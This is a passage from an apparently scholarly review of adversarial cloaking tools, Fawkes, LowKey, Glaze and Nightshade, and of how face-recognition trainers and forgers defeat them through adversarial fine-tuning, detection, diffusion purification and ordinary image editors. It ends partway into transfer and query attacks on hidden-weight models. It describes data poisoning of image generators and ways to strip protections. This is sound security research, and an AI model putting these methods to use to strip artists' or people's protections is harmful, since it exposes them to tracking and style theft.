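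Simple image processing did not help the trainer much. Blurring the pictures left protection above 98% and reduced the model's accuracy on other people by up to 18%. JPEG compression weakened the cloaks but damaged ordinary accuracy more. A trainer with a much more robust model than the owner's surrogate cut protection to 64%. Shan and colleagues restored full protection by allowing a more visible cloak, but an owner would have to choose this setting before knowing she needed it. They acknowledged that a later workaround could expose pictures protected by Fawkes.

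Cherepanova and colleagues got much worse results for Fawkes. They cloaked the gallery pictures of 100 people from FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, and measured how often two commercial services recognised those people in new pictures.

| Test | No cloak | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 closest matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
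| Azure, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The Fawkes paper tested the services on one person and a small gallery. Cherepanova and colleagues used hundreds of people, and for Amazon they added a million pictures of strangers. They also argue that Fawkes assumes the trainer will fit a model to each person's photographs, whereas large systems usually compare vectors from a fixed feature extractor. The row for 50 matches matters because a police officer may accept a list of suspects.

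LowKey had weaknesses too. It left visible spots and texture changes on people's skin, and when a slightly fainter version was used, Amazon's 50 matches included the right person 17.2% of the time. Full-size photographs were harder to protect than small ones. In a test with ten people, Amazon's success rate by the same measure was 32.5%, even with the strongest cloak. Cherepanova and colleagues warned that "specially engineered robust systems" might get around the tool.

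### A game in which the owner cannot take back a move

The Fawkes and LowKey papers mostly tested cloaks against existing recognition systems. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues objected that this treats the contest as a single round. They modelled it as a repeated game in which either side can change its method between rounds and the trainer can use any pictures collected so far.

Suppose Alice uses one cloak in 2020 and a better one from 2021. In 2022 the trainer finds a method that resists the first cloak but not the second. The trainer can then build Alice's gallery from her 2020 pictures alone. The better cloak doesn't help her, because her face has hardly changed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research showing that a model trained on pictures of a person at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30.

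The owner's cloak therefore has to work against every method the trainer may adopt for as long as her face remains recognisable, while the trainer only needs a method that defeats the cloaks already in its archive. This assumes that the trainer kept the photographs, because a company that had stored only the feature vectors could not run a new extractor on them. The same argument applies to artists' cloaked pictures.

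### Training on the tools' own output

In August 2020, Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive, said the company could use Fawkes to make its model better at reading altered pictures. Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's creators, replied that such training "does not work against a poisoning attack". He argued in the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* that the company would not know which of its photographs were cloaked, and that training on them would therefore corrupt its model.

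Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested a version of Ton-That's idea that avoids Zhao's objection. The trainer makes its own cloaked pictures with the public tool instead of looking for them online, so it knows which pictures have cloaks and whom they show.

The researchers used FaceScrub, which has over 50,000 pictures of 530 people, and put 70% of each person's pictures in the gallery. In each trial, one person cloaked all her gallery pictures at the tool's strongest setting, and the other 529 cloaked none. They measured how often the system misidentified new, uncloaked pictures of her, and averaged the results over 20 trials, each with a different person.

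They tested LowKey and two versions of Fawkes, the original 0.3 and version 1.0 from April 2021. A system using WebFace, an ordinary extractor, misidentified cloaked users in 55% to 77% of new pictures, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for uncloaked users.

The researchers next fine-tuned a WebFace extractor on ordinary and cloaked pictures of 265 people, half of the collection, for only 500 steps of 32 pictures each. They then tested it on cloak users from the other half. None of the three cloaks raised the error rate for these users above that for the average person. A fixed set of examples was enough because a user cannot recompute her cloak for the new extractor. The extractor also resisted the cloaks on PubFig, a collection of 150 celebrities that the researchers had not used for training.

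The tools' output may not account for all of the improvement, because the fine-tuning started from a version of the WebFace extractor that Fawkes's creators had already adversarially trained. That does not help the owner, since the trainer could download the same extractor.

This kind of training may already have happened outside the laboratory. According to BGR, the Fawkes team reported evidence in early 2021 that Azure had been adversarially trained against its cloaks, and quickly updated the tool. The University of Chicago described the exchange as a "cat-and-mouse arms race". An ordinary upgrade of Azure's model might have looked much the same to outsiders.

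### Finding the cloaked pictures

A trainer can also look for cloaked photographs and discard them, if the person has uncloaked ones online. Shan and colleagues had expected detection to be difficult because Fawkes computes a different cloak for every picture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier on cloaked and uncloaked pictures of 25 people, then tested it on pictures of 20 other people. For both LowKey and Fawkes at its strongest setting, the classifier flagged 99.8% of the cloaked pictures (recall), and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked (precision).

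Fainter cloaks were only slightly harder to detect, with a recall of 98.4% for Fawkes at its lowest setting. A detector trained only on Fawkes also recognised LowKey's cloaks with 99.4% accuracy, but a detector trained on LowKey found only 43.9% of Fawkes's strongest cloaks.

The precision figure comes from a test with equal numbers of cloaked and clean pictures. If 1,000 of a million scraped photographs were cloaked, the same detector would catch about 998 of them. It would also flag about 2,000 clean pictures, so two-thirds of the flagged pictures would be wrongly flagged. A trainer who only wants clean data can discard those without losing much. The mistakes would matter more if the police used the detector to pick out people who hide from face recognition, a danger that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention.

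### Waiting for a better model

A trainer may be able to defeat cloaks without knowing they exist. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this by keeping the same cloaked pictures and changing only the feature extractor, which they did not train on cloaks.

| Feature extractor | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Fails | Protects | Protects |
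| Celeb1M | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Fails | Fails | Protects |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | Fails | Fails | Mostly fails |

Fawkes 0.3 protected people only against WebFace, the extractor on which it computed its cloaks. Version 1.0 computed its cloaks on Celeb1M and caused a 100% error rate on that extractor, but the cloaks did not transfer to MagFace or CLIP.

Without changes, CLIP misidentified 17% of ordinary FaceScrub pictures and 29% of those cloaked with LowKey. Fine-tuning it on faces cut the error rate on ordinary pictures to below 5% but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. The researchers then blended the original and fine-tuned weights in a 40:60 ratio. The blended model misidentified 8% of ordinary pictures and 16% of cloaked ones. LowKey therefore still doubled the number of errors, but the model would recognise its user in about five pictures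 out of six.

A trainer can also avoid CLIP's lower accuracy on ordinary pictures by running MagFace first and using the robust model only when MagFace finds no close match. In the researchers' test, this combination was at least as accurate as MagFace on ordinary pictures and kept most of the robust model's resistance to cloaks.

The Fawkes and LowKey results show that a trainer can defeat a cloak by changing models, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly cloaks lose effectiveness over time. Fawkes 1.0 came out after both MagFace and CLIP, so its failure shows poor transfer to models that already existed. Version 0.3 predates both, but it also failed against earlier models. LowKey and CLIP appeared in the same month, although the weight-blending method came later.

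An experiment on object recognition isolates the effect of time more clearly. The researchers used PGD to compute perturbations against four ImageNet classifiers available in 2015, attacking all four together with an ε of 16/255. They then tested later models on the same perturbed images. The table gives each model's top-1 accuracy.

| Model | Year | Clean images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
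| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 77% | 11% |
| Dual Path Network-107 | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ResNeSt-101 | 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the attack nearly ineffective against the later models. That is too strong when only a model's first answer counts, since even ViT-16 lost 26 percentage points of accuracy. It fits better when a model may give five answers, where ViT-16's accuracy fell only from 97% to 86%. The attack's power also declined unevenly, as the 2019 result shows, but it declined without anyone training these models to resist the old perturbations.

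Even a slow decline is serious for someone who needs protection for years. Their cloak has to survive every new generation of recognition models, because a trainer can keep using any model that defeats it. If a cloak has an independent 70% chance of surviving each of five generations, its chance of surviving all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 95% per generation, the chance is still only about 77%. The true figures would be higher, because real generations share designs and training data, so a cloak that survives one is probably more likely to survive the next.

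### Old pictures and mixed cloaks

Updating Fawkes did not protect users whose earlier pictures had the older cloak. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked half of a person's gallery pictures with version 0.3 and the other half with version 1.0. Celeb1M's error rate was 6%, compared with 100% when all the pictures had the newer cloak. The older cloaks had barely moved their pictures in Celeb1M's feature space, so the model could still match a new photograph of the person to one of them, regardless of how far the newer cloaks had moved the other half.

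One uncloaked photograph can do the same harm. Shan and colleagues had already found that protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of a person's training pictures were clean. They suggested posting many more cloaked pictures, or running a second account whose pictures were altered to resemble the owner's in feature space. With the second account, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the owner's pictures were clean. That experiment used a classifier that learns boundaries between people. Adding many cloaked pictures to the gallery does little against a nearest-match system, which can still identify the person from a single good match.

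Most adults who might use a cloak already have uncloaked photographs online. A trainer could avoid cloaked pictures entirely by restricting its gallery to those posted before the first face cloaks came out. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worry that the tools could leave some people worse off, because someone who would otherwise have posted nothing might trust a cloak and start posting. They conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition.

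Their experiments made the trainer's task easier by using curated photo collections with reliable names and having only one person use a cloak in each trial. Other choices favoured the cloaks. The researchers cropped and aligned the faces beforehand, so the cloaks did not have to survive an unknown service's processing, and they counted a face as recognised only if the first match was correct. These choices affect the error rates, but in any case the trainer could still adapt after the cloaked photographs were published.

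### Giving each user a secret key

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested using secret randomness, which would protect a user only if it made her cloak different enough from everyone else's. But all the cloaks must exploit weaknesses of the same recognition models, which probably limits how different they can be.

Randomness alone does not provide this protection. In *Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection*, Sanchez-Matilla, Li and colleagues (2020) hid the content of scenes such as hospitals by choosing a surrogate model and an image-processing step at random each time they updated the perturbation. This made the perturbation less dependent on any one model. But a trainer with access to the method could run it many times and learn the same range of perturbations that its users produce.

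Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, built cloaks that depend on each user's secret 256-bit key. Their system, ARFP, feeds the key into the network that generates the cloak. During training, a second network tries to restore the original picture without the key, and the first learns to make this difficult. Someone with the correct key can recover a close copy of the original, but a key with even one wrong bit produces a badly distorted picture.

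The researchers attacked ARFP, Fawkes and a 2024 cloak called Chameleon with three restoration methods. The table shows how often recognition still failed afterwards.

| Cloak | DiffPure | CycleGAN | BINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 23.1% | 18.4% | 10.1% |
| Chameleon | 70.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| ARFP | 93.4% | 86.5% | 91.2% |

The key alone was not enough. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the key but without the restoring network, protection under the BINN attack was only 24.5%. With the restoring network but no key, it was 41.2%.

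ARFP is a serious attempt to solve the problem the 2021 study left open, but it has not succeeded. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the pictures, but they did not test fine-tuning a recognition model on the protected pictures, an attack that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had used to defeat Fawkes and LowKey. They also assumed that the attacker could not see the protection system's internal parameters, and they offer no cryptographic proof of security.

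The key creates a risk that Fawkes did not have. Anyone who steals it can restore the pictures the owner protected with it, including copies that a company has already scraped.

### Cloaks since 2021

Newer methods have improved on Fawkes in some respects, but their makers report incomplete protection even against existing models. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) compares several cloaks made for individual people. With ArcFace as the surrogate, OPOM protected 68.5% of pictures against ArcFace and 43.3% against IR50, another recognition model. AdvCloak was more consistent, averaging 65.7% over six models, but its average fell to 54.6% if the system could return five matches.

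Trainers also have better tools for removing cloaks, including diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. In diffusion purification, the trainer adds noise to the cloaked picture until it obscures the perturbation, then has the model remove both. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes this process and proposes a cloak that interferes with it, but the trainer can still choose a different purifier after the owner has posted the picture.

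Some cloak developers now test against a wider range of purifiers. *AEGIS* (2025), which protects three-dimensional face avatars, tested its cloaks against 49 transformations, including compression, denoising and neural face restoration. With the less visible version of the cloak, a recognition model not used to compute the cloak verified the person's identity in 4.83% of cases on average, and in 15% after the most damaging combination of transformations. This is better evidence than a single JPEG test, although all 49 transformations existed when the developers designed the cloak.

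The standard test can also underestimate a determined tracker. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) describes a system that adds each newly recognised photograph to its gallery, and reports that this is much more effective than searching a fixed gallery. Each picture on which a cloak fails helps the system recognise the next, so a cloak that protects most pictures may not protect the person for long.

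To avoid recognition, people can instead change how they look when a camera photographs them. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed coloured patterns to wear on the face. The patterns worsened the results of every recognition model tested in simulation and showed promise in trials with people. This is evasion, so the wearer can switch to a new pattern when the camera's operator changes models, but cannot change the pattern in footage the operator has already stored.

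## Art protection: Glaze and Nightshade

An artist who lives on commissions has to show her work online, and anyone who downloads about 20 of her pictures can train an image generator to imitate her style, which is called style mimicry. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, timed the training at under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The mimic fine-tunes a general text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, on her pictures, with her name in the captions. A prompt containing her name then produces new pictures in her style.

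Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists. Over 95% of the artists posted their work online, and 53% of those had cut back because of AI mimicry or expected to. Glaze, a free program that cloaks artwork against mimicry, was meant to let them keep posting. The University of Chicago group that had made Fawkes released it in March 2023. The group later added Nightshade, which is meant to damage models that companies train on scraped pictures. By June 2025, people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

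### How Glaze shifts a style

Stable Diffusion has an encoder that compresses each picture into a smaller set of numbers, called a latent. A denoiser network learns to produce latents that fit a caption by removing noise step by step, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. Because the denoiser learns from latents rather than pixels, a cloak that changes a picture's latent also changes what the denoiser learns from that picture.

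Shan and colleagues first tried Fawkes and LowKey on art, but both did poorly, even with highly visible cloaks. A face-recognition model only has to keep information about identity, while a generator's encoder has to keep enough to rebuild the whole picture, including objects, layout, colours and style. The older tools altered all of these features at once, so they used most of the permitted change on features an artist doesn't need to hide.

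Glaze concentrates on style without having to define it. It uses an image generator to redraw the artwork in another style, for example as an oil painting by Van Gogh. The redrawn copy has the same subject and layout, so its latent differs from the original's mainly in style. Glaze then solves:

min_δ Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))) subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the artwork, δ the cloak, Φ the encoder and Ω(x, T) the copy redrawn in the target style T. The limit p applies to LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people. In practice the program adds a penalty to the distance when LPIPS exceeds p. If p is 0.05, a cloak that measures 0.04 adds no penalty, and one that measures 0.07 adds a penalty of 0.02 times a chosen weight.

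Glaze chooses the target style at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance from the artist's own style. An artist is best protected by using the same target for all her work, because the forger's model then learns to associate her name with one consistent wrong style.

### How Nightshade changes the meaning of a word

Glaze protects one artist against a forger who fine-tunes a model on her work. Nightshade aims at general models, and tries to make them link a word to the wrong object. Suppose the word is "dog" and the wrong object is a cat. Nightshade takes pictures of dogs, with truthful captions, and perturbs each one:

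min_δ Dist(F(x_dog + δ), F(x_cat)) subject to |δ| < p

A person who checks a Nightshade image in the training data sees a dog with a caption about a dog, but the model's feature extractor produces features that resemble a cat's. After training on enough of these images, the model draws cats when a user asks for dogs.

A cruder attack would post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. *Nightshade* (2023) reports that perturbed pictures achieve the same effect with less than a fifth as many samples. Across four diffusion models, 50 samples gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. The paper also reports that 50 samples aimed at one prompt are likely to succeed against SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. In a model trained on 200 samples aimed at "hat" or "handbag", attention had moved to features of the wrong object.

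Fifty poisoned pictures can affect a model trained on billions because only clean pictures of the same thing dilute their effect. The number required is roughly 2% of those clean pictures. That is 50 for a word with 2,500 clean pictures, but it would be 20,000 for a word with a million. The small numbers in the headlines therefore apply to words that are fairly rare in the training data, or to a model fine-tuned on a modest collection.

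### What Glaze's developers measured

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on pictures by four working artists and 195 historical painters. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the cloaked pictures, showed artists the imitations beside the originals and asked whether the protection had worked.

| Test | Artists who judged the protection successful |
|---|---|
| No cloak | 4.6% |
| Glaze, ordinary fine-tuning | 93.3% |
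| Forger's encoder differs from Glaze's | over 90% |
| Commercial mimicry service | over 92% |
| Three-quarters of the pictures uncloaked | 87.2% |
| Forger adds noise or compression, then tries to repair the damage | over 85% |
| Forger trains the encoder on Glaze's output | over 88% |

The cloak was visible on close inspection, but more than 92% of the artists said they would post pictures with it. Nearly a third would have accepted a cloak four times as strong and visible to anyone.

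Radiya-Dixit and colleagues defeated the face cloaks by fine-tuning on the tools' own output, so the last row of the table is surprising. When Shan and colleagues tried the same approach against Glaze, it weakened Glaze's influence but also spoiled the generated pictures. They explain the difference by what the two kinds of model produce. A small leftover shift usually doesn't change which name a face-recognition system returns, but it still shows in a generated picture because a generator's output varies continuously.

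That is a reasonable explanation, but the scoring also helped Glaze. The artists counted an ugly imitation as a success for the protection, so any countermeasure that left noise or blur would look like a failure. For the tests of repairing the damage, Shan and colleagues describe running the repair software on the finished imitations, but a forger could instead clean the artworks before training on them.

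### An attack that had no use for the code

Glaze's developers write on its website that they made the program free but not open source, "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". The 2023 paper had already published the method and its formula, so only the working code and any changes in later versions stayed secret. The developers also argue on the website that each artwork gets a different cloak, which an attacker would find hard to locate.

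Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. Glaze's developers were unable to share its code, so the researchers ran version 1.1.1 of the Windows program as a black box. They also tested Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, whose code is public. Mist attacks the encoder, as Glaze does, while Anti-DreamBooth attacks the denoiser. They set all three tools to maximum protection.

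The study covered five historical artists and five living ones. For each artist, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated images for ten prompts. They tried four ways of getting round the cloaks:

- adding a little random noise to the pictures before training
- purifying them with another diffusion model, a method called DiffPure
- adding noise and then running a program that enlarges pictures, which they called noisy upscaling
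- IMPRESS++, a more elaborate purification that uses the image model's internals

Noisy upscaling is a small change to a method Glaze's developers had already tried, compressing an image and then upscaling it. The upscaler made the compression damage worse because it had been trained only on images with random noise. Hönig and colleagues therefore added random noise instead of compressing the image. The noise masked the cloak, and the upscaler then replaced the noise with plausible detail.

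To score the results, they showed paid online annotators two pictures, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. The annotators chose the one that matched the style better or, in a separate test, the one that looked better. With ten prompts and five annotators for each comparison, every artist received 50 judgements per test:

success rate = (judgements that prefer the picture from protected art) / 50

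A rate of 50% means the annotators could not tell the two sources apart, and an effective cloak would push the rate close to zero. The median rate for noisy upscaling was above 40% for all three tools. The method did as well on the living artists (43.5%) as on the historical ones (42.2%). This answers an objection Glaze's developers had raised to an earlier purification method, that it worked only for painters the model already knew.

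So the annotators still slightly preferred the pictures from unprotected art, and some trace of the cloaks probably remained. The rate rose further when the researchers kept the best of the four methods for each prompt, though this gave the forger four attempts against one.

More damaging for Glaze, pictures made from protected art won 30% of comparisons even when the forger made no attempt to get round the protection. The developers' own figures implied at most 10%, because such a picture can win only if its imitation succeeded, as happened in 6% of protected cases in their tests, or its rival's failed, as happened in 4% of unprotected ones. The two teams compared their fine-tuning scripts and found small differences in the software library and settings, which an artist can't control.

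None of the four methods used knowledge of how Glaze computes a cloak. A forger removing a cloak only needs a good model of what ordinary pictures look like, whereas an attacker evading a classifier has to find a particular direction in which the classifier is weak, which is much easier with access to the code or weights. IMPRESS++, the most complicated method, had no significant advantage over noisy upscaling. Closed code may have discouraged other attacks, though we can't count attacks that were never written. It did not slow these four, and it made independent testing harder.

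The study's main weakness is that its annotators were not artists. Hönig and colleagues approached artists, but most were reluctant to help expose the limits of tools they relied on. The researchers argue that customers are mostly laypeople too, and that an imitation good enough for them can cost an artist her income. Protection also varied considerably between artists. Some kept much more than the median, but none of the tools lets an artist check whether she is one of them.

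### The update and the next remover

The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the attack removes the artist's own pixels along with the cloak, badly degrading faces, textured paintings and high-contrast work. Flat, smooth styles such as cartoons are more vulnerable. The team first tested its own version of the attack. When Hönig and colleagues sent their code, the team acknowledged that it produced better pictures.

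In June 2024 the Glaze team released version 2.1, which added resistance to noisy upscaling. By September *GLEAN* (2024) had described a remover trained on the output of version 2.1, with promising results. The remover tries to isolate and subtract the cloak instead of redrawing the picture with a diffusion model. That would avoid much of the damage the team had complained of.

### LightShed

The fullest version of this idea is LightShed, which Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2025. They ran ordinary pictures through the public protection tools to get a clean and a protected version of each, then trained a model on both until it recognised what the tools add. Given an unfamiliar picture, the model detects whether a perturbation is present and, if so, estimates and removes it.

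The Glaze developers had counted on each artwork's cloak being different. Foerster replied, as quoted by Fast Company Middle East, that the cloak looks different each time but "it's still the same process that is applied". A model can learn a process from enough examples of its results. Keeping the code closed doesn't prevent this, because anyone can download the free desktop program and make matched pairs of original and cloaked images. Only limiting who can run the program, and how often, would make this harder, and Glaze requires an invitation only for its web version.

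LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade and flagged none of the clean ones. In 2023, Shan and colleagues gave a general-purpose detector 20 genuine works by an artist and tested whether it could pick out cloaked pictures. It found fewer than 53% of them, and more than a third of the pictures it flagged were clean. The two tests involve different tools, so they are not strictly comparable, but the 2023 detector had been given no examples of the protection program's output, while LightShed had.

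Foerster and colleagues also report that what LightShed learns carries over between perturbation techniques, so a single model can recognise pictures from several tools, and a trainer who scrapes the web doesn't need to know which one an artist used. It is uncertain how well this holds for future tools. The makers of a new version could test it against LightShed before release, but a trainer could download that version and use it to make new training pairs.

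### What filtering does to Nightshade

A trainer who can detect Nightshade's pictures can filter them out. Suppose an attack needs 50 perturbed pictures to reach the model. If the filter misses 0.02% of perturbed pictures, people would have to post about 250,000 to get 50 through. Nightshade could then hardly poison the model, except perhaps through a very large campaign aimed at one word.

If companies filter out pictures treated with Nightshade, an artist can't use it to punish them for ignoring her wishes, but her pictures stay out of training, which may be all she wanted. *Nightshade* notes that such a filter would work as a "do-not-train" filter. A company that ignores a written request not to scrape her pictures would then exclude them to protect its model.

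Whether companies would discard protected pictures or clean them depends on how much they need the pictures and how expensive cleaning is. The LAION collection has about five billion images, so even ten million protected pictures would be only 0.2% of it, and a trainer could discard them with little loss. A forger who wants one artist's style may have only 20 pictures to work with and will clean them instead. LightShed can help with either approach. If cleaning becomes cheap enough, large trainers may also prefer it, and the artist's pictures would then be used for training without harming the model.

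LightShed's measured false-alarm rate of zero may understate the true rate. A detector that makes no mistakes on 1,000 clean pictures could still have a true error rate of about 0.3%, which would wrongly discard 15 million pictures from a collection of LAION's size. A company might accept that loss, but it would be a bigger problem if the mistakes clustered in particular kinds of art, because the model would then learn less about that art.

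A trainer can also make the encoder less sensitive to the perturbations, which removes the need to find the poisoned pictures. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes SRL-VAE, an encoder built for this purpose. Its developers fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 LAION pictures, varying the share of Nightshade pictures and the strength of the perturbation. Nightshade's success rate stayed low throughout. With such an encoder, a poisoned picture of a dog can stay in the training set, and the model still learns about dogs from it.

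At least for Nightshade, this weakens the earlier finding that robust training does not help against art cloaks. If the robust encoder's weights were public, artists could compute new perturbations against it, but only for work they had not yet posted.

### Ordinary image editors as purifiers

By 2026 a forger could remove the protections without a specialised tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues gave protected pictures to general image-editing models with a plain instruction such as "Denoise this image". They used four open models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX, and one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator. They did not adapt the models to the protections, and they assumed that the attacker knew nothing about how the protections worked.

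The method removed protections in eight case studies covering six schemes, including some for faces and some for watermarks. The general models did better than specialised attacks, including noisy upscaling and LightShed, in the four studies that compared them. In a user study of style protection with Mist, people judged the cleaned pictures to be of high quality and true to the original style, and clearly preferred them to LightShed's. Glaze attacks the same part of the model as Mist, so the result probably extends to Glaze, but a test on Mist does not establish that.

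The researchers tried eight pairs of prompts and reported the best, which makes the attack look more effective. A forger would have to judge for herself which pair had worked, but she probably could, since she would have a picture to look at and the model takes only minutes to fine-tune.

Pleimling and colleagues offer several reasons why general models are so good at removing the protection. Most of these models compress a picture into a latent before editing it, which tends to drop faint details that don't contribute to its appearance. They have also learned what pictures normally look like from enormous collections of clean images. A setting called strength controls how much noise the model adds before rebuilding the picture. Too little noise leaves the cloak in place, and too much changes the content, such as the identity of a face. Larger and newer models removed more of the protection,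 so it will probably keep weakening as image generators improve.

The cloak's maker could respond by computing a cloak designed to survive the purifier. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with two protection schemes and report that their denoiser still easily removed the resulting cloaks. One scheme was UnGANable, which perturbs photographs of faces to stop certain generators from reconstructing and altering them. In a small test on UnGANable, 17% of the cloaks designed to survive the denoiser did so. However, the defenders knew exactly which purifier they would face, and artists normally don't have that information.

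The researchers suggest hiding perturbations in the broad, low-frequency variations of a picture, because an editing model is less likely to discard these. Only one scheme they examined does this, a watermark called VINE. It held up better against denoising but failed when they cropped the picture by 0.7%.

Protection is also harder when the forger's model differs from the surrogate model the artist used. Most art cloaks depend heavily on how one family of encoders maps pictures to latents, and newer attacks exploit this by adjusting the latent features directly. In 2023, Shan and colleagues found that Glaze still worked when the encoder changed, but they tested only three encoders. Hönig and colleagues later found that switching to a different script removed much of the protection, even with the same version of Stable Diffusion.

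### Moving the protection into the model

Some mimicry does not involve cloaked pictures. Glaze's developers say that it does little to protect styles that a general model has already learned, such as Van Gogh's. In March 2025, users of ChatGPT's new image generator made huge numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Cloaking new Ghibli artwork would not have prevented this. According to the University of Cambridge, OpenAI responded with safeguards that block some requests for the styles of living artists.

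Developers could go further and build protection for artists into the image model itself. The protection would then no longer have to be fixed before an artist posts her work, because a developer can revise the model afterwards. The revision would also cover pictures that she never cloaked. But this requires a developer who wants to protect artists, and Glaze was designed for artists who could not count on that. It would also do little about open models already in circulation, since a forger can keep using an old copy.

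### Whether to publish attacks on a cloak

When an attack on Glaze is published, artists learn that the tool is weak and forgers learn how to beat it. In June 2024 Ben Zhao, who leads the Glaze project, criticised Nicholas Carlini, one of Hönig's co-authors, on a public chat server. Carlini replied in *Why I attack* (2024) with a general rule for disclosing security flaws.

When to disclose a flaw depends on whether anyone can fix it. When Carlini found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, he gave OpenAI 90 days to fix it before publishing. As a student, he found a serious flaw in his university's enrolment system and kept quiet for four years, because nobody was left who could fix it and students had to use the system. If an encryption method is broken, new software can use a better one, but anyone who has already downloaded files encrypted with the old method can now read them,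 and more files are exposed each day the flaw stays secret.

Carlini compares Glaze to broken encryption because a new version cannot protect copies people have already downloaded. Artists can decide to stop posting, but only if they know the tool has failed. He therefore argues for publishing attacks on it immediately, although he and his colleagues first sent the Glaze team a draft to check for errors.

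His argument is strongest for pictures that artists have not posted yet. His claim that the damage from such a flaw has basically already happened is weaker. A forger who has cloaked pictures can't do harm with them until he learns how to clean them, so publishing the attack can hurt artists who relied on the tool earlier. The extra harm here was probably small, because the attack combined standard tools that predated Glaze, and a forger could have found it by trying them.

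The Glaze team, by contrast, argues that imperfect protection is worth having. It compares Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways past them. It adds that artists are harmed every day and understand that they will have to update their tools and cloak their pictures again.

The comparison with spam filters is weaker than it looks, because a filter applies its current rules to new mail, whereas cloaking a picture again doesn't change the copy a forger already has. Updates do protect new work, though, which can be valuable. More than 81% of the artists in Shan and colleagues' survey said that their style had changed over their careers, and half of those cared less about the theft of their old styles. Glaze also somewhat hinders forgers who make no effort to get around it, since a rate of 30% is well below 50%.

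Hönig and colleagues warn that an insecure tool may persuade artists that it is safe to release work they would otherwise have held back. This is a narrower claim than the one the team attributes to them, that imperfect protection is worse than none. An artist who would post anyway loses little more than some image quality and a few minutes of computing by using Glaze. More than half of the artists in the survey had cut back on posting or planned to, and they are the ones at risk if they start posting again because they trust the cloak.

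Foerster and colleagues publicised the LightShed result but did not release the software openly. They told the University of Cambridge that artists must know they are still at risk. The record for *Lightshed Artifact* (2025), dated January of that year, is public, but its files are restricted. According to LightShed's website, people can request the code by email for research use only.

This lets artists learn of the weakness without giving forgers a finished tool, and it probably delayed them for a while. But it has the same limit as Glaze's closed code. A competent programmer could build something similar, because the published description explains where the training data came from and the protection tools are still free to download. Pleimling and colleagues informed the makers of the protections they had defeated and published their own code. Forgers hardly need that code, since the attack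 consists of giving a picture to an ordinary image editor and asking it to remove the noise.

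## Hidden weights and secret keys

Glaze's developers kept their code closed, but any forger could download the cloaked pictures and study them. A company that runs an image classifier or an AI assistant on its own servers can hide much more, because outsiders can send in pictures and receive answers but can't see the model's weights. Attackers therefore have to craft perturbations using surrogate models or repeated queries.

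### What an attacker can do without the weights

A transfer attack is developed on a surrogate model and, if it works, needs only one submission to the target. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested 264 transfer attacks on each of three image collections, combining 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms. Undefended models correctly classified 96.3% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 80.4% of clean ImageNet photographs, but both scores fell to 0.0% under the most effective of the 264 attacks. Hiding the weights therefore did not protect these models against an attacker who chose the best surrogate and algorithm.

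Most attackers will choose less well. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) averaged the results of nine transfer attacks over many targets. Perturbations computed on undefended surrogates raised the error rate of undefended ImageNet models from 24% to 57%. Sitawarin and colleagues' attacks may have done better partly because their surrogates included a public ResNet-50, the same architecture as their ImageNet target.

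A query attack needs no surrogate. If a service returns a score s for the correct label, the attacker can estimate the gradient one pixel value at a time:

∂s/∂xᵢ ≈ [s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

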